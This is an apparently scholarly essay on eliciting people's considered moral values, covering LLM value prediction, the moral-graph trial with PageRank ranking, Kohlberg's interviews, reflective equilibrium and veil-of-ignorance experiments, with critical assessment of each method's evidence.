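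People also tend to give similar answers about some values, which makes prediction look easier than it is. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, 74.6 per cent of predictions were within one point, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The highest corrected figure for any value was 0.48, for humility.

Twenty participants compared a chart based on their own answers with one based on the model's predictions, without knowing which was which, and 15 chose their own. Some of the other five had good reasons for preferring the model's. One had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers near the middle. So a person's own answers are not a perfect standard either.

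Participants also rated replies that a language model wrote on their behalf to questions such as "What does love mean to you?". They did not know what each reply was based on. The table gives the average ratings of replies to questions that participants wrote themselves, on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| Basis for the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
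| Their questionnaire answers | 4.62 |
| Randomly chosen values | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to theirs | 2.27 |

The replies based on random values are especially useful for judging the values-card trial, which had no comparison of this kind. They scored well above the replies based on opposite values, and some participants said they were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. These ratings reflect style as well as values, but they show that people can partly recognise themselves in a text that has nothing to do with them.

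Yun and colleagues also let participants read the model's explanations for its predictions, and some began to doubt their own answers. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model predicted 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. When he read its explanation that he didn't really think about this, he seemed to accept it. He may have realised that his first answer was just the one people are expected to give. But the model's only evidence was his silence, and Yun and colleagues treat the case as an example of people trusting a fluent explanation too readily.

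Thirteen participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as evidence of how people perceive the model, not of its accuracy. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), a follow-up paper, concludes that the AI had reshaped how participants saw themselves. The same could happen in a values-card interview, where a chatbot restates each answer before asking the next question. Yun and colleagues could at least compare what people said later with a questionnaire from before the explanations.

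### Life stories and games

An interviewer can also start with a person's life and leave moral questions for later, or leave them out. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), an AI interviewer asked people where they grew up, how an important relationship had shaped them, and what they liked and disliked about their job. It had instructions to look for specific memories and to follow up on brief answers. With this approach, people don't have to begin by defending a position on an issue like abortion. But each question had a time limit, and the 30 seconds allowed for questions about childhood and relationships was too short for a long story.

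In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) used role-playing games in which participants played themselves in realistic situations, made decisions and explained them to the other players. A language model then used the researchers' notes and the participants' accounts to write a moral profile of each person. To check the profiles, the researchers gave participants new dilemmas from the same area, had the model predict their answers from the profiles, and compared the predictions with the actual answers. This is a clear improvement on asking people if they approve of their profiles, though De Ninno and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

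Researchers could test a values card by asking strangers to predict the interviewed person's choices in new cases. If the card describes what that person pays attention to, strangers who read it should predict better than strangers who read a card chosen at random. Better predictions wouldn't prove that the person held the value before the interview, since the interview might have changed their later choices too. A failed test would be more informative, because a card that doesn't help predict any of a person's choices is probably not a good account of how they choose.

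### Kohlberg's interview

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed an interview about moral dilemmas, beginning with a study of boys in Chicago in the 1950s. In his best-known story, a man named Heinz learns that a chemist has discovered a drug that might save his wife, who is dying of cancer. The chemist charges ten times what the drug costs to make. Heinz can raise only half the money, so he steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether he should have done that, and why. The interviewer then asks whether Heinz should steal the drug if he doesn't love his wife, or if the dying person is a stranger.

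Kohlberg studied how people justify their answers to moral dilemmas. A scorer compares the reasons with a manual and assigns the person to a stage of moral development, from a concern with punishment at the bottom to general principles of justice at the top. Two people who disagree about what Heinz should do can be at the same stage. The interview cannot replace a values card because the stage does not describe what a person values and participants do not approve their scores.

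Kohlberg's interview has been tested much more thoroughly than values cards. His colleagues found that different scorers usually agreed when rating the same transcript. When researchers interviewed the same people again a few weeks later, the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.95, though the participants ranged from children to adults, which tends to raise such a correlation. Values cards have no comparable results. Researchers could easily have two chatbots interview the same person separately and ask independent readers whether the cards describe the same value.

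Consistent scores can still be misleading. If Haidt is right that people mostly find reasons after reaching a verdict, Kohlberg's interview may measure how well they defend their verdicts. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that the scoring undervalued people who approach moral problems through care and relationships. Kohlberg decided in advance what mature moral reasoning looks like, just as Klingefjord and colleagues decided in advance what a value looks like.

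Kohlberg's habit of changing the story would be a useful addition to the values-card interview. The participant who began with Jesus did this unprompted when she imagined a Muslim or a Buddhist in place of the Christian girl. Her answer showed that she valued adherence to the religion she believed was true, rather than to religion in general. An interviewer trained by Kohlberg would probably have asked her more about that, but the chatbot asked her to think only about her own conversations and left the card unchanged.

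## Judging which value is wiser and building a moral graph

A values card states one thing a person cares about, but it doesn't show which should come first when two values conflict. Participants in the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial therefore judged, after their interviews, whether some of the values on the cards were wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues combined these judgments into a network called a moral graph. The Institute had proposed both the cards and the graph in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (August 2023) as a way to guide AI systems. The comparison is also a reflective exercise, because each participant has to consider whether one way of living improves on another.

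### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a particular person and context, if the person no longer needs the other value in that context once they have learned to choose by the first. This can happen because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with something else that matters. They take these two ideas from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, respectively. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of someone torn between honesty and tact. If they come to care about respect for the people they talk to, that may help them decide when to be blunt and when to be gentle.

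A change of priorities does not count as a gain in wisdom. For the question about the boy who refused to do his homework, participants' cards included instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moves from discipline to curiosity may have become wiser, since both can give a child a sense of achievement and curiosity may do it better. But moving from curiosity to family life means deciding that a different good matters, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus. Participants did not rank either curiosity or family life above the other.

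This definition does not depend on any complete moral theory. A parent can learn that curiosity works better than discipline without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true, which is an advantage in a study of the general public. But the requirement that someone "no longer needs" the old value is demanding. A child who loves astronomy still has to brush his teeth and learn irregular verbs, so curiosity is wiser than discipline only in contexts where it can do everything that discipline did.

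### Judging the stories

Participants judged stories instead of applying this definition directly. Each read three short stories about a fictional person who used to live by one value and now lives by another, with the two value cards alongside. They then said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Klingefjord and colleagues used stories because they wanted to know whether one value improved on the other, and asking people to compare the values directly might only have shown which one they liked more.

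To write the stories, GPT-4 first grouped cards that could plausibly be more or less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it stated what both values were really about, what the fictional person now understood about the old value, and how what they paid attention to had changed. It then turned these statements into a story. The system showed each participant the three stories closest in topic to their own card.

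In the published example, the narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "when motivation is an issue". They used to push themselves to stick to routines and often felt exhausted. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that required no discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity can be a more enjoyable and sustainable way to achieve things.

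Most readers would probably agree that this person became wiser, but a reader could sincerely answer "yes" and still think the boy in the original question needs firmer rules. The story is about an adult with a new hobby, who loses nothing by following their curiosity. The boy spends all his time at his computer, so he may already be very curious, just not about his homework.

The definition also concerns someone who has learned to choose by the new value, but the reader knows that experience only through the narrator's account. Klingefjord and colleagues believe people can assess such changes without having lived through them, but admit they cannot guarantee that participants understood "wiser" in the intended sense.

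### From answers to a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues write the moral graph as *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*), where:

- *S* is the set of scenarios, such as the parent's message about homework.
- *C* is the set of contexts, which are short descriptions of what matters morally in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes these.
- *U* is the set of users, meaning the participants.
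- *V* is the set of values, in the form of cards, after the system has merged duplicates.
- *E* is the set of edges, which are arrows from one value to a wiser one in a given context.

An edge enters the graph if a majority of participants agree that the second value is wiser than the first. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial described a stricter rule. Participants could also say that the person had become less wise, or that the two values were unrelated. The researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were spread too evenly.

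The difference matters because few people can have judged each edge. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they gave 1,500 answers. The final graph has 100 edges, so each edge received at most 15 answers on average, and fewer if some answers went to pairs that did not become edges. Eight of 15 answers are enough for a majority. If the public were evenly split between "yes" and "no" about a pair of values, a random group of 15 would still produce a "yes" majority half of the time.

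### Ranking the values

To find the best values for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone wandering around the graph. At each step they usually follow an arrow to a wiser value, but sometimes they jump to a value at random. A value's score is the share of time they spend there. With *n* values and a probability *d* of following an arrow, the score of a value *v* is

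score(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* × the sum of score(*u*)/out(*u*),

where the sum covers every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, and out(*u*) is the number of arrows that leave *u*. The probability *d* is called the damping factor and is usually 0.85. From a value with no outgoing arrows, the wanderer always jumps at random, so its contribution is spread equally over all *n* values.

Suppose that there are five values. B, C and E each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. Nothing points to B, C or E, so they all have the same score, *b*. A and D also receive this basic amount, plus whatever comes through their arrows:

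A = *b* + 0.85 × 3*b* = 3.55*b*

D = *b* + 0.85 × 3.55*b* ≈ 4.02*b*

The five scores must add up to 1, so *b* is about 0.095.

| Value | Incoming arrows | Score | Score without the arrow from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| B, C and E | 0 | 0.09 each | 0.13 each |
| D | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

D wins with one incoming arrow, although A has three. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this result, which they compare to filling an unusual job. If everyone in the world votes for a candidate, the most widely known person will probably win. If everyone instead names the best person they know, and a recruiter follows the chain of referrals, the recruiter may find someone most voters have never heard of. Klingefjord and colleagues think voting on values, or averaging them, would similarly lose what the wisest participants have learned.

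But the top position can depend on a single arrow. Without the arrow from A to D, D falls from first place to joint last. With it, A would need at least seven incoming arrows to overtake D. So in this example, a handful of people who read one story about A and D can outweigh everyone who judged the other pairs. The real graph has 100 arrows for 85 values, or about 1.2 incoming arrows per value, and some of its top values may well depend on equally few judgments. A mistake at the top would be serious, because one proposed way of training an AI system on the graph uses only the highest-ranked value for each context.

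PageRank also assumes that if D is wiser than A, and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Different people may have judged the two pairs after reading different stories, and perhaps nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold over one step but needs more research.

Klingefjord and colleagues' best evidence for the ranking comes from the abortion question. A language model found 60 interviews in which the participant said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They take this as a sign that the graph can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it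 concerns one value that about 13 people expressed. A fuller test would also follow the different values expressed by the other 47 or so.

### What the graph looked like

The graph from the trial contained only one small cycle, a loop of arrows in which each value is wiser than the one before it, all the way back to the start. The Institute also reported that disagreement about direction led the researchers to drop only two of the 71 potential edges that had enough answers. The Institute took this as a sign that people disagree about values less than they seem to. It also found cases where a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either.

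These results are encouraging, but a graph with so few edges has few chances to form a loop. GPT-4 also chose which pairs to compare and wrote a story that favoured one direction, so some of the consistency may come from GPT-4.

The cases of agreement show that people from different parties can agree, but not how often they do. Neither version of the edge rule requires support from both parties, though the stricter one should remove an edge if many people in one party reject it. Under the simple majority rule, an edge could pass with 60 per cent in favour even if most of its supporters belonged to one party.

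Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles to appear where a question is really a struggle for power, with a winner and a loser. But majority voting can produce cycles without one. Suppose a third of people rank three values X, Y, Z from wisest to least wise, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then think X is wiser than Y, two-thirds think Y is wiser than Z, and two-thirds think Z is wiser than X, so the graph has a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. The researchers ignored the edges in the one cycle they found, which was reasonable for such a small cycle but would be harder to justify in a larger graph with many cycles.

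### Whether participants accepted the result

After the graph was complete, the researchers showed each participant their own card alongside two neighbouring cards, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise. They asked whether the position of the participant's card was fair, and 89 per cent said it was.

This figure has been reported as showing more than participants were asked. According to the main text of Klingefjord and colleagues' paper, the question was about the position of one card, and participants saw three cards out of 85. But the abstract says that 89 per cent thought the final moral graph was fair, and an appendix says that in 89 per cent of cases, people whose value had been judged less wise endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* reports that 89 per cent agreed that both the process and its output were fair. A participant could also think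 the result was fair without agreeing that the other value was wiser than their own.

The appendix version would be the most interesting for eliciting considered values, because it would mean that people had come to prefer another value after comparing it with their own. The participant whose card was "Religious Adherence" shows why the wording matters. Her card ended up in a part of the graph topped by "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs ChatGPT to consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and their own conscience. She had refused to encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion. She might accept that other people had fairly voted for the top value and still object to it for the same reason.

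Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about the whole process, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. 70.3 per cent agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent that they had gained respect for the other participants. These are the ratings that compared favourably with Pol.is.

It is unclear how much of that advantage came from the graph and how much from the interview. One of the two Pol.is studies also used the abortion question and began with 25 replies that participants in the graph trial had written before the chatbot questioned them. So people in that study judged something close to snap answers, while people in the graph trial judged polished cards. To isolate the effect of the graph, researchers could interview everyone, then have half of them vote for cards directly and the other half judge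 the stories.

### Testing whether the stories persuade

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If it did this well, participants' answers may partly reflect its skill at writing persuasive stories. A chatbot that argues for a target rating poses the same problem, although here participants could at least see which change they were being asked to approve.

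The simplest check would be to reverse the stories. GPT-4 could write about someone who followed their curiosity from hobby to hobby, finished nothing, and then discovered that a little discipline let them enjoy astronomy. The researchers could show each version to a different random group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent approved the move from discipline to curiosity. If only 15 per cent approved the reverse, the edge would look sound. If 70 per cent did, the edge's direction would mostly depend on which story GPT-4 had happened to write.

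Participants could approve both versions without being gullible, since an exhausted person may need more curiosity and a scattered person more discipline. The definition allows for this, because under it a value is wiser *for a person* in a context. But the arrows in the graph apply to everyone in the context, so they cannot show that each value is wiser for some people.

The Institute hopes that a future superintelligent AI could extend the graph with new values and edges for humans to check. It says this would work only if the AI could not produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes, a condition that already matters with GPT-4. People would also still have to be able to check the reasoning, and a series of sound steps would have to not end somewhere bizarre.

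### Cards that seem to suit every question

Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted the values to apply beyond the three questions in the trial. To test this, they showed participants cards that other people had written, some for the question the participant had chosen and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to the chosen question. Participants selected cards from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the other two 38.3 per cent of the time.

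Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise well. That may be right, since patience with someone who is confused is useful whether they ask about abortion or homework. But the result could be the same if the cards were too vague to distinguish between questions. A card that advises an AI to help people think critically is hard to reject for any question. They also claim that the cards are fine-grained enough to make clear which value applies where. That claim is somewhat weakened if a card from a question about the weapons used at the Capitol suits a girl considering an abortion just as well as a card written for her.

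The way the system chose cards also weakens the test. It started with 24 cards that were either popular or new, then showed each participant the six closest in meaning to their own, so a card from another question appeared only if it already resembled something the participant valued. The result shows that people find such cards useful in their own scenario, but not that a typical card transfers to a new one. Adding a few randomly chosen cards, and some written for a very different setting such as a restaurant kitchen, would help separate general values from vague ones. If participants still selected about 38 per cent of the added cards, vagueness would be the better explanation.

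### Later work and outside responses

The 2024 paper ended with plans to train a model on a larger graph and find out whether people liked using it. In a proposal on Manifund, a research funding website, the team expected to release a dataset, a trained model and an academic paper after four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists the project as funded and in progress, and describes the larger graph as "synthetic", which suggests that language models would supply much of its content. The institute's *Wise AI* project includes a tool that automatically evaluates which of two responses to a moral situation is wiser. This is much cheaper than asking 500 people, but it can't show what any of those people would think on reflection.

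*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by members of the Institute and a large group of academics, makes the moral graph part of a broader programme. They argue that it is not enough for an AI system to do what its operator wants, because the operator may be a company whose goals are bad for people. Full-stack alignment means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. For example, a person may want meaningful connection with friends, but a social media company measures this as daily active users, advertisers as advert views, and investors as quarterly revenue, until hardly anything remains of what the person wanted.

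As a remedy, they propose "thick models of value". "Thick" refers to how a system represents values, not to how long or how carefully someone reflects. A ranked list of preferences doesn't record why a person prefers one thing to another, and a slogan can mean almost anything. A thick model adds structure, for instance by accepting only certain kinds of criteria as values, or by requiring a new value to improve on an old one. The moral graph, which the paper uses as a case study, does both. They suggest that AI representatives could use such graphs to negotiate with companies on the public's behalf when decisions happen too fast for a vote.

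The paper adds no new trial of the graph. It describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Its open questions include whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, whether the resulting values can reliably guide an AI system in ways that users would endorse, and how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. The reversed stories would begin to test the last of these.

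No independent group appears to have repeated the trial, perhaps because the field is so small. *Aligning to context*, an entry in an outside survey of AI alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of about five full-time people work on this general approach. Outside reactions have mostly been brief. In *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a forum post, one reader liked how the graph collects judgments about wisdom but doubted that it would do much for AI alignment, and thought it might be more useful for helping groups of people understand one another.

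## Showing people conflicts among their own judgments

Participants in the moral graph trial judged stories that GPT-4 had written about other people's values. An interviewer can also prompt reflection by showing someone two of their own judgments that conflict and asking what they want to change. The person then supplies most of the material, although the interviewer still chooses the cases.

This is the idea behind reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify rules of logical inference. Rawls later brought it into ethics. Philosophers usually apply it to their own views, but an interviewer could take somebody else through the same steps:

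1. Describe a few cases and ask for a verdict on each.
2. Ask for a principle that covers those verdicts.
3. Describe a new case in which the principle might give an answer the person would reject, and ask for a verdict.
4. If the verdict and the principle conflict, point this out and ask which should give way. The person can change the verdict, drop or amend the principle, or leave the conflict as it is.
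5. Check the result against all the earlier cases, and repeat until the person has nothing left to change.

### One person, three cases

Suppose the interviewer asks Mara about a rescue boat that can reach either five swimmers or one. She would send it to the five, and in the switch case she would divert the trolley. When the interviewer asks what principle covers both answers, she says people should always save the most lives.

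In the third case, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy patient and sharing out the organs. Mara says the surgeon must not do this, which conflicts with her principle.

She could decide that the surgeon should operate after all, but she is more likely to add an exception: save the most lives, unless you would have to kill someone to do it. This fits her verdict about the surgeon but not her verdict about the switch, because diverting the trolley also kills someone. She might decide that she was wrong about the switch, or she might narrow the exception so that it only forbids using a person's death as the means of saving others. Diverting the trolley would work just as well if the side track were empty, but the surgeon's plan needs the patient's organs. With the narrower exception, her principle fits all three verdicts.

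If Mara thought of that distinction herself, the interviewer has learned something that her verdicts alone didn't show. If the interviewer suggested it, she may have accepted it only because it resolved the conflict. It would therefore be useful to record who proposed each change.

An interviewer could start with a person's general judgments instead of their verdicts about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". Somebody may be more certain that slavery is wrong than of any verdict about a trolley problem.

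### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Mara has adjusted only her verdicts and her principle to fit each other, which philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Norman Daniels defended a wide version, in which people also consider the arguments for rival principles and draw on background theories, such as theories about what persons are or how societies work.

A wide interview might ask Mara what would happen if surgeons sometimes killed patients for their organs. She might answer that people would stop going to hospital and more of them would die. That gives her a reason to condemn the surgeon and keep her original principle. She could also read a good defence of a principle she had never considered and come to prefer that principle to her own.

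The wide version makes it harder for someone to settle on a view just because they have never heard an alternative. But it gives the interviewer more influence, because somebody has to choose which theories and arguments to discuss.

### Scoring a position

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A position consists of commitments *C*, which are the sentences a person accepts, and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles. The model gives each position three scores between 0 and 1:

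- Account (*A*) measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
- Systematicity (*S*) is high if a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness (*F*) measures how many of the starting commitments the person has kept. New commitments cost nothing.

The total is

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub>*A* + α<sub>S</sub>*S* + α<sub>F</sub>*F*,

where the three weights add up to 1.

Each score is 1 − *x*², where *x* is a penalty. For account, every commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds one point, and every implication that the person hasn't accepted adds 0.3. For faithfulness, every starting commitment the person has dropped or reversed adds one point. In both cases, *x* is the number of points divided by the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number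 of sentences that follow from the theory.

For Mara, the list contains her three cases and two principles, "always save the most lives" and "never kill one person to save others". She starts with only her verdicts on the three cases. The table compares three positions she could end up with, using two sets of weights. Beisbart and colleagues used the first set in their examples, and the second gives much more weight to faithfulness.

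| Final position | *A* | *S* | *F* | *Z* with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | *Z* with weights 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the most lives, so the surgeon should operate | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.968 |
| Never kill to save others, so she should leave the switch alone | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Keep all three verdicts, reject both principles | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.912 | 0.984 |

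Under the first set of weights, Mara should tell the surgeon to kill the patient, but under the second she should keep her verdicts and do without a general principle. Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, but they leave open how to set them. In an interview, Mara would in effect set them herself whenever she decided what to give up.

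The model also can't find Mara's solution, because the narrower exception isn't on the list. If it were, that one principle would cover all three verdicts and score a perfect 1 with any weights. A real interview therefore has to leave room for principles nobody had thought of at the start.

### Where the process stops

The computer alternates between picking the best theory for the current commitments and picking the best commitments for that theory, and it stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops, because each change raises the total score and the number of possible positions is finite.

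But it doesn't always stop at the best position. It reached the highest possible score in 95 per cent of 500 runs from random starting commitments, and in 88 per cent of another 500 runs with random weights. Each step revises either the theory or the commitments while the other stays fixed, so the computer can miss an improvement that requires changing both at once. Even in the highest-scoring positions, the theory could fail to match the commitments exactly. The two matched exactly in about 71 per cent of all runs in the first set and 57 per cent in the second.

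Sometimes the starting commitments support two incompatible theories equally well. In one example, the computer chose between them at random, so two people could begin with the same views, make no mistakes, and finish with incompatible principles.

These examples had only seven sentences, and the computer compared every possible theory at each step, which no person could do. Someone being interviewed is probably more likely to stop too early. If Mara has nothing left to change, the interviewer could start again from a different principle and see whether she reaches the same position.

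### One case against a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested how people respond to a case like the surgeon's. Participants judged six short stories online. One group's last story was the transplant case, which nearly everyone condemns, while the control group's had no moral content. Everyone then used an unmarked slider to rate their agreement with the principle that, when lives are at stake, people should always use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible.

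In the first experiment, 67 people completed this session and another about six hours later. The transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, both immediately (*d* = 0.79) and in the later session (*d* = 0.59). A second experiment with 117 people found the same pattern.

The second experiment also included people who rated the principle only after the six-hour delay. Those who had read the transplant case still agreed with the principle less than the control group did. If one person from each group were picked at random, the control participant would give the higher rating about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the case had no effect. This is the best evidence that people weren't just trying to look consistent, because several hours and several unrelated stories separated the case from the principle.

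About two-thirds of those who started each experiment never came back. Their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who returned, which is somewhat reassuring. A bigger limitation is that nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the experiments show a difference between groups but not how many people changed their minds. They also measured agreement only with the principle, so they can't show how often people would have changed their verdict on the surgeon instead.

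Some participants may not have changed their minds. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people may not think of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary". Those people would notice this implication only when they read the transplant case, and they would then agree with the sentence less because they had never believed such a killing was acceptable.

Lerner and Leslie (2013) point out that people often accept false generalisations such as "All ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't. People may accept moral principles just as loosely, which Lerner and Leslie think is a reason not to favour principles over cases by default. When Mara said "always", she may only have meant "usually". An interviewer could check by asking whether she can think of any exceptions before presenting a counterexample.

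### Two dilemmas at once

Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, had people face two conflicting cases at the same time. In one, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from three workers towards one. In the other, flipping a switch opens a trap door that drops a large man in front of the boxcar, killing him and saving five people. In the first experiment, some of the 300 participants saw only one case, while others saw both at once and had time to flip one switch or neither.

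When people saw only one case, 75.5 per cent would divert the boxcar in the first and 41 per cent would drop the man in the second. When they saw both, 18.1 per cent would divert the boxcar, 45 per cent would drop the man and 37.2 per cent would do nothing.

Much of the fall from 75.5 to 18.1 per cent could happen without anyone changing their view. Someone willing to flip either switch has a good reason to choose the trap door, because it saves five people instead of three. If everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar, and no one's views changed, 41 per cent should drop the man, 34.5 per cent should divert the boxcar, and 24.5 per cent should do nothing. The table compares these predictions with what people chose. It also includes a second experiment, which used the version that asked people what they would do.

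| Choice | Predicted, experiment 1 | Actual | Predicted, experiment 2 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the man | 41% | 45% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Divert the boxcar | 34.5% | 18.1% | 46.1% | 23% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% | 12.5% | 34.5% |

In both experiments, only about half as many people diverted the boxcar as their separate judgments would predict. Most of that difference came from people choosing to do nothing instead. So seeing the cases together seems to have changed some people's answers, mainly by making them less willing to act.

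The answer that disappeared was Mara's, to divert a boxcar but not drop a man. Her principle, that nobody may use a death as a means, can justify treating the cases differently. But Barak-Corren and colleagues note that few people can state this principle without help. It is much easier to say "never kill" or "save as many as you can". If people feel they need a principle they can put into words, comparing cases may push them towards the simplest one available, much as Wilson's students chose posters that were easy to praise. They may give up a distinction they care about because they can't explain it.

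Many people's refusal to act was also less firm than it looked. When the researchers told people that their first choice was no longer available, 19 of the 30 who had chosen to do nothing said they would drop the man. When asked what they *should* do, 18 of 32 gave that answer. An interviewer who recorded only the first choice would probably have thought that all these people cared more about not killing than about the number of lives saved.

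### Choices that break a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) reports the experiment closest to the full interview. The researchers first asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries for money to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. A rule that someone selected could determine a choice for them, with real money at stake. Participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and the researchers showed them where their choices had broken a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

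People selected these rules about 85 per cent of the time, then broke them about as often as people who had not selected them. When they saw a violation, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. They left just over a third of the violations unresolved.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The researchers showed the students pairs of their answers that should match according to standard economic theory, and asked whether it made sense for the answers to be the same or different. They didn't ask the students to accept any rules beforehand.

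Among the 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of those possible in their first answers to 8.4 per cent by the end. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of those possible. The average student's willingness to take risks did not change noticeably. The questioning seems to have made answers less erratic without pushing them all in one direction, as a good elicitation procedure should.

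In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants gave up particular choices more than three times as often as rules. Horne and colleagues' participants seem to have lowered their opinion of the principle instead. One likely reason for the difference is that people hold some judgments much more firmly than others. Few people have strong feelings about a choice between two lotteries, but almost everyone is sure that the surgeon should not kill the patient. Beisbart and colleagues' model treats all commitments as equally strong, which they recognise as a limitation. An interviewer could ask how confident someone is in each judgment before revealing any conflict, and then see whether they revise the one they were less confident in.

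Some participants who left violations unresolved may have been tired or confused, but others may have still wanted both the rule and the choice. An interview that continues until no conflicts remain would force this second group to pretend they had resolved theirs.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Self-interest can also make a person's judgments conflict. Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in that society. Researchers have asked people to choose this way and then compared their answers with answers given without the veil.

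*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven such experiments with over 6,000 participants. In the footbridge case, people first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people in danger, so they would have a five in six chance of surviving if the man was pushed and a one in six chance if he was not. They then answered the usual question of whether pushing him is acceptable. People who had done this exercise gave more utilitarian responses than those who had not. Huang and colleagues found similar effects on a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a choice between donating real money to a more effective or a less effective charity. They report that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspectives could explain the results.

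In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that these findings support consequentialist ethics. This seems too strong, because the exercise almost guarantees that a self-interested person will prefer to save five. Someone who thinks the man has a right not to be pushed can agree about the odds but deny that they settle whether pushing him is right. Rawls did not let the people behind the veil assume that they were equally likely to be in any position, and he thought they would protect the worst-off.

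In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), 2,508 people across five studies chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped members of a group in a harvesting game. Those who didn't know how well placed they would be in the group were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even if changing it would have benefited them. This could mean that choosing without this knowledge revealed what they thought was fair, or that they were defending an answer they had just committed to. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say that results could differ in other applications and cultures.

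The veil is probably most useful when people have an obvious stake in the answer. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether hospitals short of ventilators should give priority to younger patients. Older participants usually opposed this, but supported it if they had first considered what they would want without knowing their age. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment exclude answers that benefit the judge, which is a good reason to prefer the answer given behind the veil. Still, some older people may sincerely believe that every patient should have an equal chance. An interviewer could show them both answers and ask which they stand by.

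### Where the method can go wrong

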